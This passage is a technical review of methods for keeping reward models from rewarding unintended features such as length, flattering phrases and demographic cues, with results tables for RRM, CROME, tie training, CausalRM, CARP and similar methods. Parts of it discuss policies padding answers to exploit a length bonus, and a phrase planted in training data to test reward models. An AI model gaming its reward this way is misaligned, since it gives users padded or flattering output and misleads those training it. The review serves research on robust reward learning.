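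This doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on IMDB. The weights might have contributed, since the experiment compared the two penalties at different strengths, with λ five to ten times as large for the unconditional penalty as for the conditional one. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work.

#### Length and discrimination

To test the penalty on length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with conditionally penalised reward models, varying λ, the number of bins and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They compared these policies, along with others trained using the unconditional version, against 56 baseline policies that used an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit deduction for length. They scored each policy by its wins and losses against the model it started from. Both versions of the penalty outperformed the baseline.

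Wang and colleagues also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. As λ increased, the top-ranked responses became shorter. They interpret this as reduced length bias, but it could equally be overcorrection, and the length of the top-ranked responses alone cannot distinguish the two. When quality causes length, a score that is independent of length penalizes good long answers.

The discrimination experiment used 35,567 conversations that mention age, gender or race, sorted into 60 demographic bins. The test consisted of yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions included the person's race and gender, and others only implied them through a name. A statistical model then estimated how much each attribute affected the decisions, with lower numbers meaning less discrimination.

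| Reward model | Attributes stated | Attributes implied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

This time the unconditional penalty did better on average, though some individual effects grew. The conditional penalty increased the effect of implied gender from 0.181 to 0.264, and both penalties increased the effect of stated age from 0.007 to 0.018. A GPT-4o judge found little change in the general quality of responses.

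Independent evidence is scarce. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) built a similar sycophancy test but left the method of Wang and colleagues out of its comparison because the code was not public.

### Choosing a penalty

Theory would predict these mixed results for a fixed penalty on varied data. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every relation between a label and an unintended attribute. In their main graph, the condition should be unconditional if the label and attribute share a common cause, but it must hold the label fixed if the label affects the attribute or selection links the two. They also show that the relation often cannot be identified from data alone, so someone who knows how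 the data arose has to specify it. Their method chooses a condition for each attribute. On images of digits that varied in both colour and rotation, it reached 54.1% accuracy on new data, compared with 24.1% for a fixed unconditional MMD penalty and 32.2% for a fixed conditional one, both applied across the sources of the data.

Wang and colleagues' experiments involve several relations. Their filtering linked concepts to sentiment, they inserted the agreeable phrase according to the label, and response length may well depend on a quality that nobody recorded. A designer with a list of unintended features might need a different penalty for each.

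Later work on fairness in reward models shows a similar split. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) constrained reward models to match annotators' preferences equally well across demographic groups, using versions of demographic parity and equalised odds. With Gemma-2-2B, parity reduced stereotyping on ambiguous questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while equalised odds reduced it only to 12.96. But when the reward model was used to pick the least toxic of ten responses, equalised odds cut toxicity to 19% of the level without selection, and parity to 46%. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, parity was better on both tests, though only barely on toxicity.

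A reward model can also reduce a penalty that compares scores across prompts while still preferring different answers for men and women. Preferences fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the model can bring the average scores for men and women together by adding the same amount to every score for prompts that mention women.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran into this problem when training a policy rather than a reward model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, which should not affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy's answers more helpful but also more dependent on the person's group. One of their remedies penalises the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts, a version of demographic parity that compares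 only averages. Another takes the answers to one prompt, swaps the words that refer to race or gender, and scores them under the other prompt alongside that prompt's own answers. Any amount that the reward model adds for the prompt itself then cancels out.

AI judges rated the version with swapped words highest for treating the two groups alike, and it lost little helpfulness. All four remedies that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. The swap also requires writing the counterfactual, and fixed rules that can turn "she" into "he" can't produce the same answer at half the length.

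## Enforcing the graph through training pairs

Instead of penalising statistical dependence, a developer can build the causal graph into the training data. For each intended feature, which has an arrow into the score, the developer adds pairs of responses that differ in that feature and labels the better one as preferred. For each unintended feature, which has no arrow, the developer adds pairs that differ only in that feature and labels them as ties. A language model can help create these pairs, for example by rewriting an answer at half the length, though it may change other things as well.

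A tie counts as half a vote for each response. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the usual penalty becomes

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points in either direction, so training moves the scores closer together.

A training pair has to match the arrow in the graph that it is meant to enforce. Suppose a developer pads an answer with 100 words and labels the padded and original versions a tie. In the earlier specification, padding makes an answer harder to read and should therefore lower its score by 1 point, but the tie would train the reward model to cancel that deduction. To forbid only the direct effect of length, the developer needs two versions that differ in length but are equally readable.

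### Responses from other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, creates new pairs without writing any new text. For each prompt, it takes the two responses from the original comparison and borrows four more from two other comparisons chosen at random. Six responses make 15 pairs, of which 14 are new. The labels follow three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the human label stands.
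- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins (eight pairs).
- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie (six pairs).

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original comparisons. Borrowed responses have the same average length as the others, so the longer response wins only half of the eight mixed pairs. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins 52% of all 15 pairs. The added pairs also dilute any preference for bold type, stock phrases and other features that don't depend on the prompt.

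Most of the new pairs are easy because off-topic responses are obvious. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs expanded the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. They then tested both reward models, built on Gemma-2-9b-it, on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

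| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

They also used each reward model to choose pairs for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval-2, where an AI judge compares a policy's responses with GPT-4's, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

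ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality only from length, reached an adjusted win rate of 48.29%. Much of RRM's gain on this benchmark may therefore come from correcting for length alone. The ties contributed little, since RRM still reached 51.73% without them.

### A pattern in the labels is not a property of the score

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal arrow from artefacts to the label. Their proof is by contradiction. If there were an arrow, the artefact and the label would remain dependent after fixing the two responses, and also after fixing how well the responses suit the prompt. They argue that the added pairs rule out this dependence.

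For a feature such as length, the first condition holds trivially in any dataset. Fixing both responses also fixes their lengths, so length cannot then vary with the label. The second condition can fail in the original comparisons, which remain in the training set, because their labels reflect any preference annotators had for longer answers.

Even perfect labels would constrain a reward model only on the kinds of pairs they cover. For example, a reward model could give every off-topic response 0 points, and every on-topic response 10 points plus 1 for each 100 words. It would fit all the added pairs, because on-topic responses score higher than off-topic ones and two off-topic responses tie. On the original comparisons, it would always prefer the longer response and be right 80% of the time. A policy in training writes mostly on-topic responses, so it would earn the full length bonus by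 padding them.

A neural network may not learn this function, and Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that theirs did not. Before training, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. After training, they added the same phrase to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, so the artefact had less influence on RRM, though it may still have had some.

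### Upgraded and degraded answers

RRM adds no new comparisons between two on-topic answers, the kind that matters most when a policy trains on the score. CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues, adds them by having the language model that lists the intended features (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) also rewrite answers. Each rewrite improves or worsens one feature, such as factual accuracy or clarity, while changing as little else as possible. In the resulting training pairs, an improved version is preferred to the original, and the original is preferred to a worsened version.

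These rewrites can introduce unintended differences. A clearer answer may also be longer, and training on that pair then rewards length as well as clarity. CROME therefore matches these pairs, along with the original comparisons, with unrelated questions and labels them ties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the longer one should not score higher for its length.

This leaves the same gap as RRM. A reward model that adds up clarity and length for on-topic answers, and gives off-topic ones zero, would still fit these pairs. To rule out such a model, a developer needs pairs of on-topic answers labeled as ties. Srivastava and colleagues tested two kinds: paraphrases of an answer, and rejected answers that a language model had rewritten to match the chosen answer's content while keeping their own style.

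Adding any kind of tie worked better than training on upgraded and degraded pairs alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench results. Ties with matched content did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. Training a model directly to ignore style should help most on this benchmark.

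Ties mattered more here than in RRM, possibly because CROME's own rewrites introduce differences that the ties have to offset. The next table shows results for the version with unrelated questions, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and training comparisons from UltraFeedback. A pairwise model reads both responses and predicts the winner, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

| Type | Method | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
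|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Pairwise | CROME | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |
| Bradley–Terry | Ordinary | 74.60% | 79.14% | 61.48% |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 74.75% | 83.46% | 65.69% |
| Bradley–Terry | CROME | 74.00% | 85.46% | 69.81% |

CROME was slightly less accurate than the others on data like its training data and more accurate on other data. A developer who tested only on held-out comparisons from that source would have rejected it. Most of its advantage over RRM on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning, and the Bradley–Terry version did worse than RRM on Chat Hard (65.83% compared with 69.15%).

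Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With four candidates, CROME's choice beat RRM's in 28% of comparisons, lost in 14%, and tied in the rest. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one, so heavier selection barely changed CROME's advantage.

Results on harmful requests were less encouraging. Choosing the highest-scoring response from more candidates made the system less safe even with CROME, though the effect was smaller than with an ordinary reward model. As the number of candidates increased from two to 32, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.18% to 39.39% with CROME and from 32.76% to 42.11% with the ordinary model.

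To check how much CROME depends on the model that writes the examples, the researchers replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT. CROME then scored 85.15% on RewardBench and 67.90% on reWordBench. They conclude that the method's strength doesn't come only from that model's knowledge. However, the change removed about half of CROME's advantage over RRM on RewardBench and 60% on reWordBench, so the quality of the model that writes the examples matters a great deal.

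### How correct labels can still reward length

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) explains why ordinary comparisons lead a model to rely on unintended features and how ties reduce this reliance. The paper studies DPO, where the score is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and assumes that this score is a weighted sum of features. The same mathematics applies to a reward model of that form.

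Let c be the winner's lead over the loser in an intended feature and s its lead in an unintended one. The gap between their scores is then w_c·c + w_s·s. The derivation replaces the usual penalty with a quadratic curve that matches it when gaps are small. The best weights satisfy

E[c²] · w_c + E[cs] · w_s = 2 · E[c]

E[cs] · w_c + E[s²] · w_s = 2 · E[s]

For example, suppose the better answer always wins, and its lead is one unit of quality in half of the pairs and three units in the rest. The winner is also the longer answer in 80% of pairs, regardless of the size of that lead. Let s be 1 when the winner is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The solution gives 0.72 points per unit of quality and 0.34 points for being the longer answer, even though the annotators made no mistakes and ignored length.

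This happens because the quadratic curve pulls every gap towards 2 points. Quality alone produces too small a gap when the winner is only one unit better, and length helps to fill it. (A gap of 2 points already strains the approximation, so the figures are only illustrative.)

Moya and colleagues call this cause *mean bias*, because winners have more of the unintended feature on average. A second cause, *correlation leakage*, can occur without mean bias. If winners are shorter whenever they lead by one unit and longer whenever they lead by three, winners and losers have the same average length. The solution still deducts a point for being longer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which offers a way to balance style between winners and losers, acknowledges that cancelling the average difference does not remove this leakage.

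Training with the usual penalty on unlimited data would give length no weight if annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, using only the intended features, and the model measured those features perfectly. The annotators in the example depart from the formula because they always choose the better answer, however close the pair. Outside such special cases, more data of the same kind makes the estimate of the unwanted weight more precise but doesn't remove the weight.

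Tie training adds pairs with c = 0 and s ≠ 0 and picks the winner of each at random. If half of the training pairs in the example are ties of this kind, the reward for being longer falls from 0.34 to 0.14, while the weight on quality rises slightly to 0.77. Under certain conditions, Moya and colleagues prove that the unwanted weight shrinks to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² are the average squared differences in the unintended feature among ordinary pairs and ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the bound is 32%.

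In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) also experiment with models other than weighted sums. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on artificial data in which unintended features correlated with quality, then tested it with that correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data.

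In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to recommend hotels from descriptions that included irrelevant details such as the age of the building. Ties raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation was reversed, without lowering its accuracy on data like the training data.

### Selecting the ties

Some ties do more good than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how adding a single tie changes a trained model's reliance on unintended features. They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of those features to the score gap. To a first approximation, the reduction from one tie is proportional to

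tanh(m/2) · a

where m is the gap the model currently gives the two tied responses. If the gap is zero, the tie has no effect. As the gap grows, the tie pushes harder, up to a limit. The other factor, a, describes whether the push reduces the model's overall reliance, after allowing for how the remaining weights adjust.

Training on a tie can increase a reward model's reliance on features it should ignore. Suppose one response is longer, the other has more bold type, and the model scores the longer one higher because its reward for length outweighs its reward for bold type. Training closes the gap by lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on bold type. If bold type varies much more than length in ordinary comparisons, the model's overall reliance on the two features increases.

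Calculating a requires detailed information about the model's parameters. A simpler rule is to choose the ties with the largest gaps, regardless of which response is ahead. In these ties, the trained model most strongly favors one of two equally good responses. If differences among ties follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary data, this is the best rule that uses only the gaps.

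The researchers tested it on the hotel task and on a safety task in which the safe response was always preferred. For the safety task, they inserted blue diamond emojis into the responses, usually more into the safe one. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-1B model after they reversed or removed the correlation.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
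|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data was 30.5%. The tests with no correlation matter because a model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well on the reversed data. On the emoji task, using all the ties reduced accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

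These results come from training a new model on the comparisons and ties together. When the researchers instead continued training the existing hotel model with all 2,000 ties, its accuracy without the correlation rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the average squared gap between the scores of equally good responses rose from 27.4 to 32.8. Retraining from scratch reduced that gap to 0.5. Better accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using the unintended feature.

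### Deciding what counts as a tie

In the hotel task, a formula determined how good each hotel was, but with ordinary responses somebody has to judge whether two are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators declare ties. Their impression is that some companies already collect such labels but leave them out of training.

They argue that forcing a choice between nearly equal responses would be riskier, because unintended features are likely to sway exactly those decisions. A developer could also collect pairs in which the better response has less of an unintended feature. Each pair has more effect than a tie, but the developer has to name the feature, and too many would train the model to penalize it, whereas ties stop changing the feature's weight once it reaches zero.

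That safeguard works only if the tied answers are equally good. If annotators who enjoy flattery rate a flattering answer and a plain one as equal, the plain one is probably better, and the flattery raised the other's rating to match. Training on that tie would teach the model to value flattery as much as the annotators do. A reader of the post raised a similar concern about features that only look good to a fallible judge. The reply was that training on ties can't improve on the most careful judgement available, but it can make the model rely less on features that fool a hasty judge.

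Tied pairs can also do harm in standard DPO training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding them worsened performance on translation and summarisation. Two DPO variants that explicitly model the probability of a tie avoided this decline.

### Knowledge, cost and the writing model

The methods differ in what they ask of the designer and where the extra work falls.

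| Method | What the designer must know | Main extra cost | Needs a model to write examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Which prompt each response answers | Training on over three times as many examples | No |
| CROME | The intended features, which a language model can list | Several language model calls per comparison | Yes |
| Tie training | Which responses are equally good | Collecting and checking ties | Only if a model writes the variants |
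| Selective Tie Learning | The same, plus the unintended feature if the ties come from altering it | Training a first model, scoring the ties and retraining | No, in its experiments |

RRM is the easiest to apply to existing data, but the theory of tie training does not cover its ties. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that responses to two different prompts usually differ in intended features as well, so labeling them a tie also affects the weights on those features. CROME's ties on unrelated questions have the same problem.

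If a language model writes the examples, its mistakes lead to errors in the labels. An attempt to degrade only the accuracy of an answer may also make it shorter, and Srivastava and colleagues list such imperfect rewrites among CROME's limitations. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than free-form rewriting, to substitute words and standardise surface details in the preferred response. For maths and code, it keeps an altered version only if elements such as numbers are unchanged. These rules need less compute than a language model and are more predictable, but they can vary only the features that someone has written a rule for.

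## Splitting the representation into intended and unintended parts

Rewriting the training pairs doesn't restrict which features the reward model can use. A developer can instead change the model so that the score depends on only some of them. A reward model first summarises the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary reward head then computes a weighted sum of all these numbers to produce the score. Several methods divide the embedding into one part for intended features and another for unintended features.

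### Separate heads for quality and length

An early method of this kind, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), dealt only with length. It gives the reward model two heads, each a weighted sum of the same embedding. Training adds their outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and fits the sum to the human labels. An extra penalty

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, moves the association with length out of the quality head and into the length head. Another penalty keeps the two sets of weights at right angles, so that the heads read different directions of the embedding. After training, the developer discards the length head, and the policy trains on r_Q alone.

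On held-out human comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head was right 82.4% of the time when annotators preferred the longer response and only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Since annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs, these figures imply that the head still scored the longer response higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

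A near-zero correlation between reward and length doesn't rule this out, because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. A reward model can reduce the correlation by subtracting the same amount from the score of every response to a prompt that calls for long answers, which doesn't change how responses to the same prompt compare.

### Two blocks and an adversary

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not need a list of unintended features. It maps the embedding to a causal block of 128 numbers and a non-causal block of 512, and the reward head reads only the causal block. Training combines five terms:

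- The *preference loss* is the usual penalty for mispredicting labels. It draws information that predicts the labels into the causal block.
- A *bottleneck on the causal block* adds noise to it and penalises its distribution for departing from a standard normal. Storing information then has a cost, so the block should keep only what helps to predict the labels.
- The *adversarial loss* trains a second head, the adversary, to predict the labels from the non-causal block, and trains the encoder that produces the blocks to make those predictions fail.
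- A *bottleneck on the non-causal block* stops that block from growing without limit.
- The *reconstruction loss* measures how well a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from both blocks together. Without it, the encoder could defeat the adversary by leaving the non-causal block empty.

The adversary and the encoder need opposite updates from the same loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the *gradient reversal layer*, which provides both in a single step. The layer passes the block forward unchanged, but on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient, which shows how to reduce the loss, by a negative constant before it reaches the encoder. The adversary therefore gets better at using the block while the encoder removes the information the adversary was using.

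In the original design, the adversary takes the same features as the main predictor. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains it to predict which of two datasets an example came from, and reversing its gradient makes the features look alike in both. CausalRM's adversary instead takes the block that the reward head doesn't use, so it removes information about the labels from that block but not from the one that determines the score. If length predicts the labels, the adversarial loss pushes length out of the non-causal block, and encoding it in the causal block can lower the preference loss.

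### What CausalRM achieved

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on maths solutions and on dialogues, using language models with 7 billion parameters. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, with GoalRM, which trains the embedding to reflect the goal of a response, and with InfoRM, which has one block with a bottleneck. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses, then the share of maths problems that a policy solved after training on its score. "Same" and "other" show whether the test data came from the same source as the training data.

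| Reward model | Maths pairs, same | Maths pairs, other | Dialogue pairs, same | Dialogue pairs, other | Policy, same | Policy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

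CausalRM beat the ordinary reward model by two or three points on most pairs and by more than six points once a policy had trained on the score. InfoRM was almost as accurate on pairs as the ordinary model, but its policy often stopped giving a final answer in the required format. In dialogue, on same-source prompts, an AI judge preferred CausalRM's policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 12.1%.

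#### Length

To test for length bias, the researchers grouped the preferred maths solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the penalty of Wang and colleagues and 0.12 for ODIN, although the last two explicitly target length. The baseline reward models strongly preferred shorter solutions, the opposite of the usual bias. A designer who assumed the usual bias and subtracted points for each word would have made this one worse.

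This test compares different solutions, and harder problems may need longer ones, so it doesn't show how padding a given solution would change its score. Another test changes only an intended feature, the correctness of the final answer. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one, while leaving the working unchanged, lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model's score in 65.0%.

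#### A planted phrase

To test sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. They also added it to 30% of both the preferred and rejected test responses. On same-source pairs, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate.

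The training objective doesn't explain this impressive result. If the insertions were independent, then whenever only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 16 times out of 17. The reward model that best fits those labels adds ln 16, or about 2.8 points, for the phrase. The phrase therefore meets the criterion that defines the causal block.

#### Removing one part at a time

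The researchers also retrained CausalRM without each of its parts. The last two columns give accuracy on the dialogue test with the planted phrase.

| Version | Maths, same | Maths, other | Phrase, same | Phrase, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| One block only | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
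| No bottleneck on causal block | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| No bottleneck on non-causal block | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| Neither bottleneck | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Without the adversary, CausalRM was less accurate on maths than the ordinary reward model, and the spread of scores across lengths rose from 0.03 to 0.13. Dividing the embedding is therefore not enough on its own.

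The bottleneck on the causal block is the only term that directly penalizes the score's use of surplus information, and removing it barely affected the phrase test on same-source data. Removing the bottleneck on the other block worsened the result on that test by almost seven points, even though the reward head does not take that block as input. That bottleneck must therefore affect the score through the language model that feeds both blocks. The extra terms help, but it is unclear whether they do so in the way the causal graph suggests.

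### Recovering the prompt from the response

CARP, by Lu and colleagues, leaves the reward head's input unrestricted and adds a separate measure of how well a response reflects the intention behind its prompt. The researchers collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. They passed each response's embedding through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses it using a small number of active features. They then trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. What the four responses share should reflect the prompt, while the quirks of each should average out. The decoder's squared error, s, should be low for a response that follows the prompt.

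In reward training, CARP replaces the usual gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses with

(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected)

where k sets the strength of the signal. Lu and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward is then the ordinary one minus k · s. This means that CARP adds a bonus for matching the prompt and leaves the ordinary reward in place, along with any points it gives for length. Padding can lose its advantage only if it also raises the decoder's error.

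The decoder's error apparently does depend on style. A language model rewrote 300 preferred responses, making half of them longer and half more sycophantic while keeping the facts. The error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Lu and colleagues read this as evidence that the decoder filters out style, but an error unaffected by style would be lower for the original only about half the time. Even if the original had the lower error in every sycophantic pair, it must also have had the lower error in at least about three-quarters of the pairs with a longer rewrite. In a separate sample of 100 responses, the correlation between error and length was only 0.01, which shows how little such a correlation reveals about the effect of changing one response.

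The decoder did no better than guessing at telling chosen responses from rejected ones (48.7%). The figure for maths was 47%, so the decoder cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one to the same problem, and the human labels have to supply that distinction.

On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83%. RRM, which Lu and colleagues adapted and trained on the same data, reached 85.93%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.51% and CARP 74.54%. CARP improved the larger model by seven points on reasoning and more than five on Chat Hard, but made it slightly worse on ordinary chat and safety.

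Using CARP to pick the best of eight responses raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 48.31% to 49.94% and left the unadjusted rate at 40.99%. In a test on rewritten answers, the ordinary reward model chose the same version, long or short, about three times in four, while CARP's choices split almost evenly. CARP also scored an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

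### Using the annotator's reason

An annotator who explains a choice gives the reward model information that the choice alone does not contain. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses this information in ReCouPLe, a method for robots. Each training example compares two recorded movements and includes a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns each movement into a vector φ, and the reward is φ · θ.

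ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_across = φ − φ_along

The reward splits in the same way, into a part along the reason and a remainder. Training fits the labels using only the part along the reason, and it penalizes the squared difference between the two movements' remainders so that the remainder can't explain the choice. A looser variant, for data with many different reasons, requires only that the two movements' rewards differ more along the reason than in the remainder. Both versions also limit the share of the reward that can lie along the reason.

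In the main experiment, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on both tasks without reasons chose correctly in 60.0% of the picking comparisons, compared with 82.0% for ReCouPLe. With camera images as input and picking and pushing as the tasks, the model trained without reasons scored 16.7% and ReCouPLe scored 70.7%. Training on four tasks raised these scores to 53.3% and 96.0%.

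Only some of the comparisons need a reason. Accuracy on picking was still 78.3% in the version without images when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. Using sixteen paraphrases of the reason gave 86.7%, slightly better than using one fixed sentence. The looser variant did best in a harder test with varied reasons and misleading background colours. It reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks after a swap, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% without reasons.

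A reason alone does not determine what the direction measures, because the encoder is trainable. In the picking task, where the larger cube is red, the encoder could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still fit every label. This fails when the same reason must also explain the placing task, where the larger cube is blue, unless the encoder learns a separate colour rule for each task. Using the same reason in both tasks therefore makes the change of colour evidence about whether the direction measures size or colour.

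The reasons in these experiments were synthetic. In the cube tasks, the reason was always the true one. In the test with varied reasons, a formula drew one at random, favouring those that contributed most to the preference. Human annotators are less dependable. Someone swayed by flattery will probably say they chose the answer because it was clear or accurate. That reason is closer than the true one to what a designer wants in the specification graph, but ReCouPLe would then have to explain the choice using the accuracy direction alone, and the encoder could fit the label by representing flattery along that direction.

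### What would justify the word "causal"

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can recover the separate factors behind a set of data from the data alone, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two independent factors each have a standard normal distribution, rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces two new factors that are also independent and standard normal, although each is a mixture of the old ones. A model can describe the data equally well with either pair. *ODIN* cites the theorem as its reason for supervising the length head. Developers also can't simply measure whether a split has worked, because the metrics for this do not always agree, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020)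 reports.

Preference labels add information, but training on them selects features that predict the label, whether or not those features cause it. In the earlier example where preference depended only on content, the best prediction gave equal weight to a noisy measurement of content and to length. Now let the causal block hold the sum of measured content and length, and let the non-causal block hold their difference.

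This split meets every requirement of CausalRM's training. The sum contains all the available information about preference in a single number. The difference is only measurement error and noise in length, so even a perfect adversary could not predict preference from it. Together, the sum and difference reconstruct both inputs exactly. But half of the sum, which is the "causal" block, is length, so padding an answer still raises its score.

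Yang and colleagues prove that the causal block is identifiable, meaning that training recovers it up to a reversible relabelling of its values. Their theorem assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in the unintended features, and that the learned block has the same distribution in all of them. In the example, the environments could be wordy and terse writers whose answers are equally good. The sum of measured content and length would be higher for the wordy group, so the second assumption would rule out that sum as the learned block. But CausalRM's loss has no term that enforces this assumption, and its training uses no environment labels. The theorem also assumes that the causal block holds everything relevant to the reward, which a noisy measurement of content does not.

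In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) identify two kinds of extra information that would be enough for this split under their assumptions. One is a *surrogate*, an observed variable that stands for the unintended feature. If the surrogate takes at least two values and shifts the unintended part of the representation enough, training can recover the part that is independent of the surrogate.

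In the example, the surrogate could be whether a writer is wordy or terse. Length itself would be a poor surrogate because good answers are longer. Using a block that was independent of length would penalize thorough answers, as the unconditional penalty did.

Their method, CARD, trains an encoder to keep one block independent of the surrogate and fits the reward to that block. On synthetic data, the recovered block matched the true one fairly well, with an average R² of 0.83. The researchers then used small language models to test sycophancy and concept bias, varying how often the misleading cue agreed with the label. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63% on sycophancy and 60% on concept bias, compared with 54% and 34% for the penalty of Wang and colleagues and 47% and 31% for an ordinary reward model. CARD was the most stable, though 60% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

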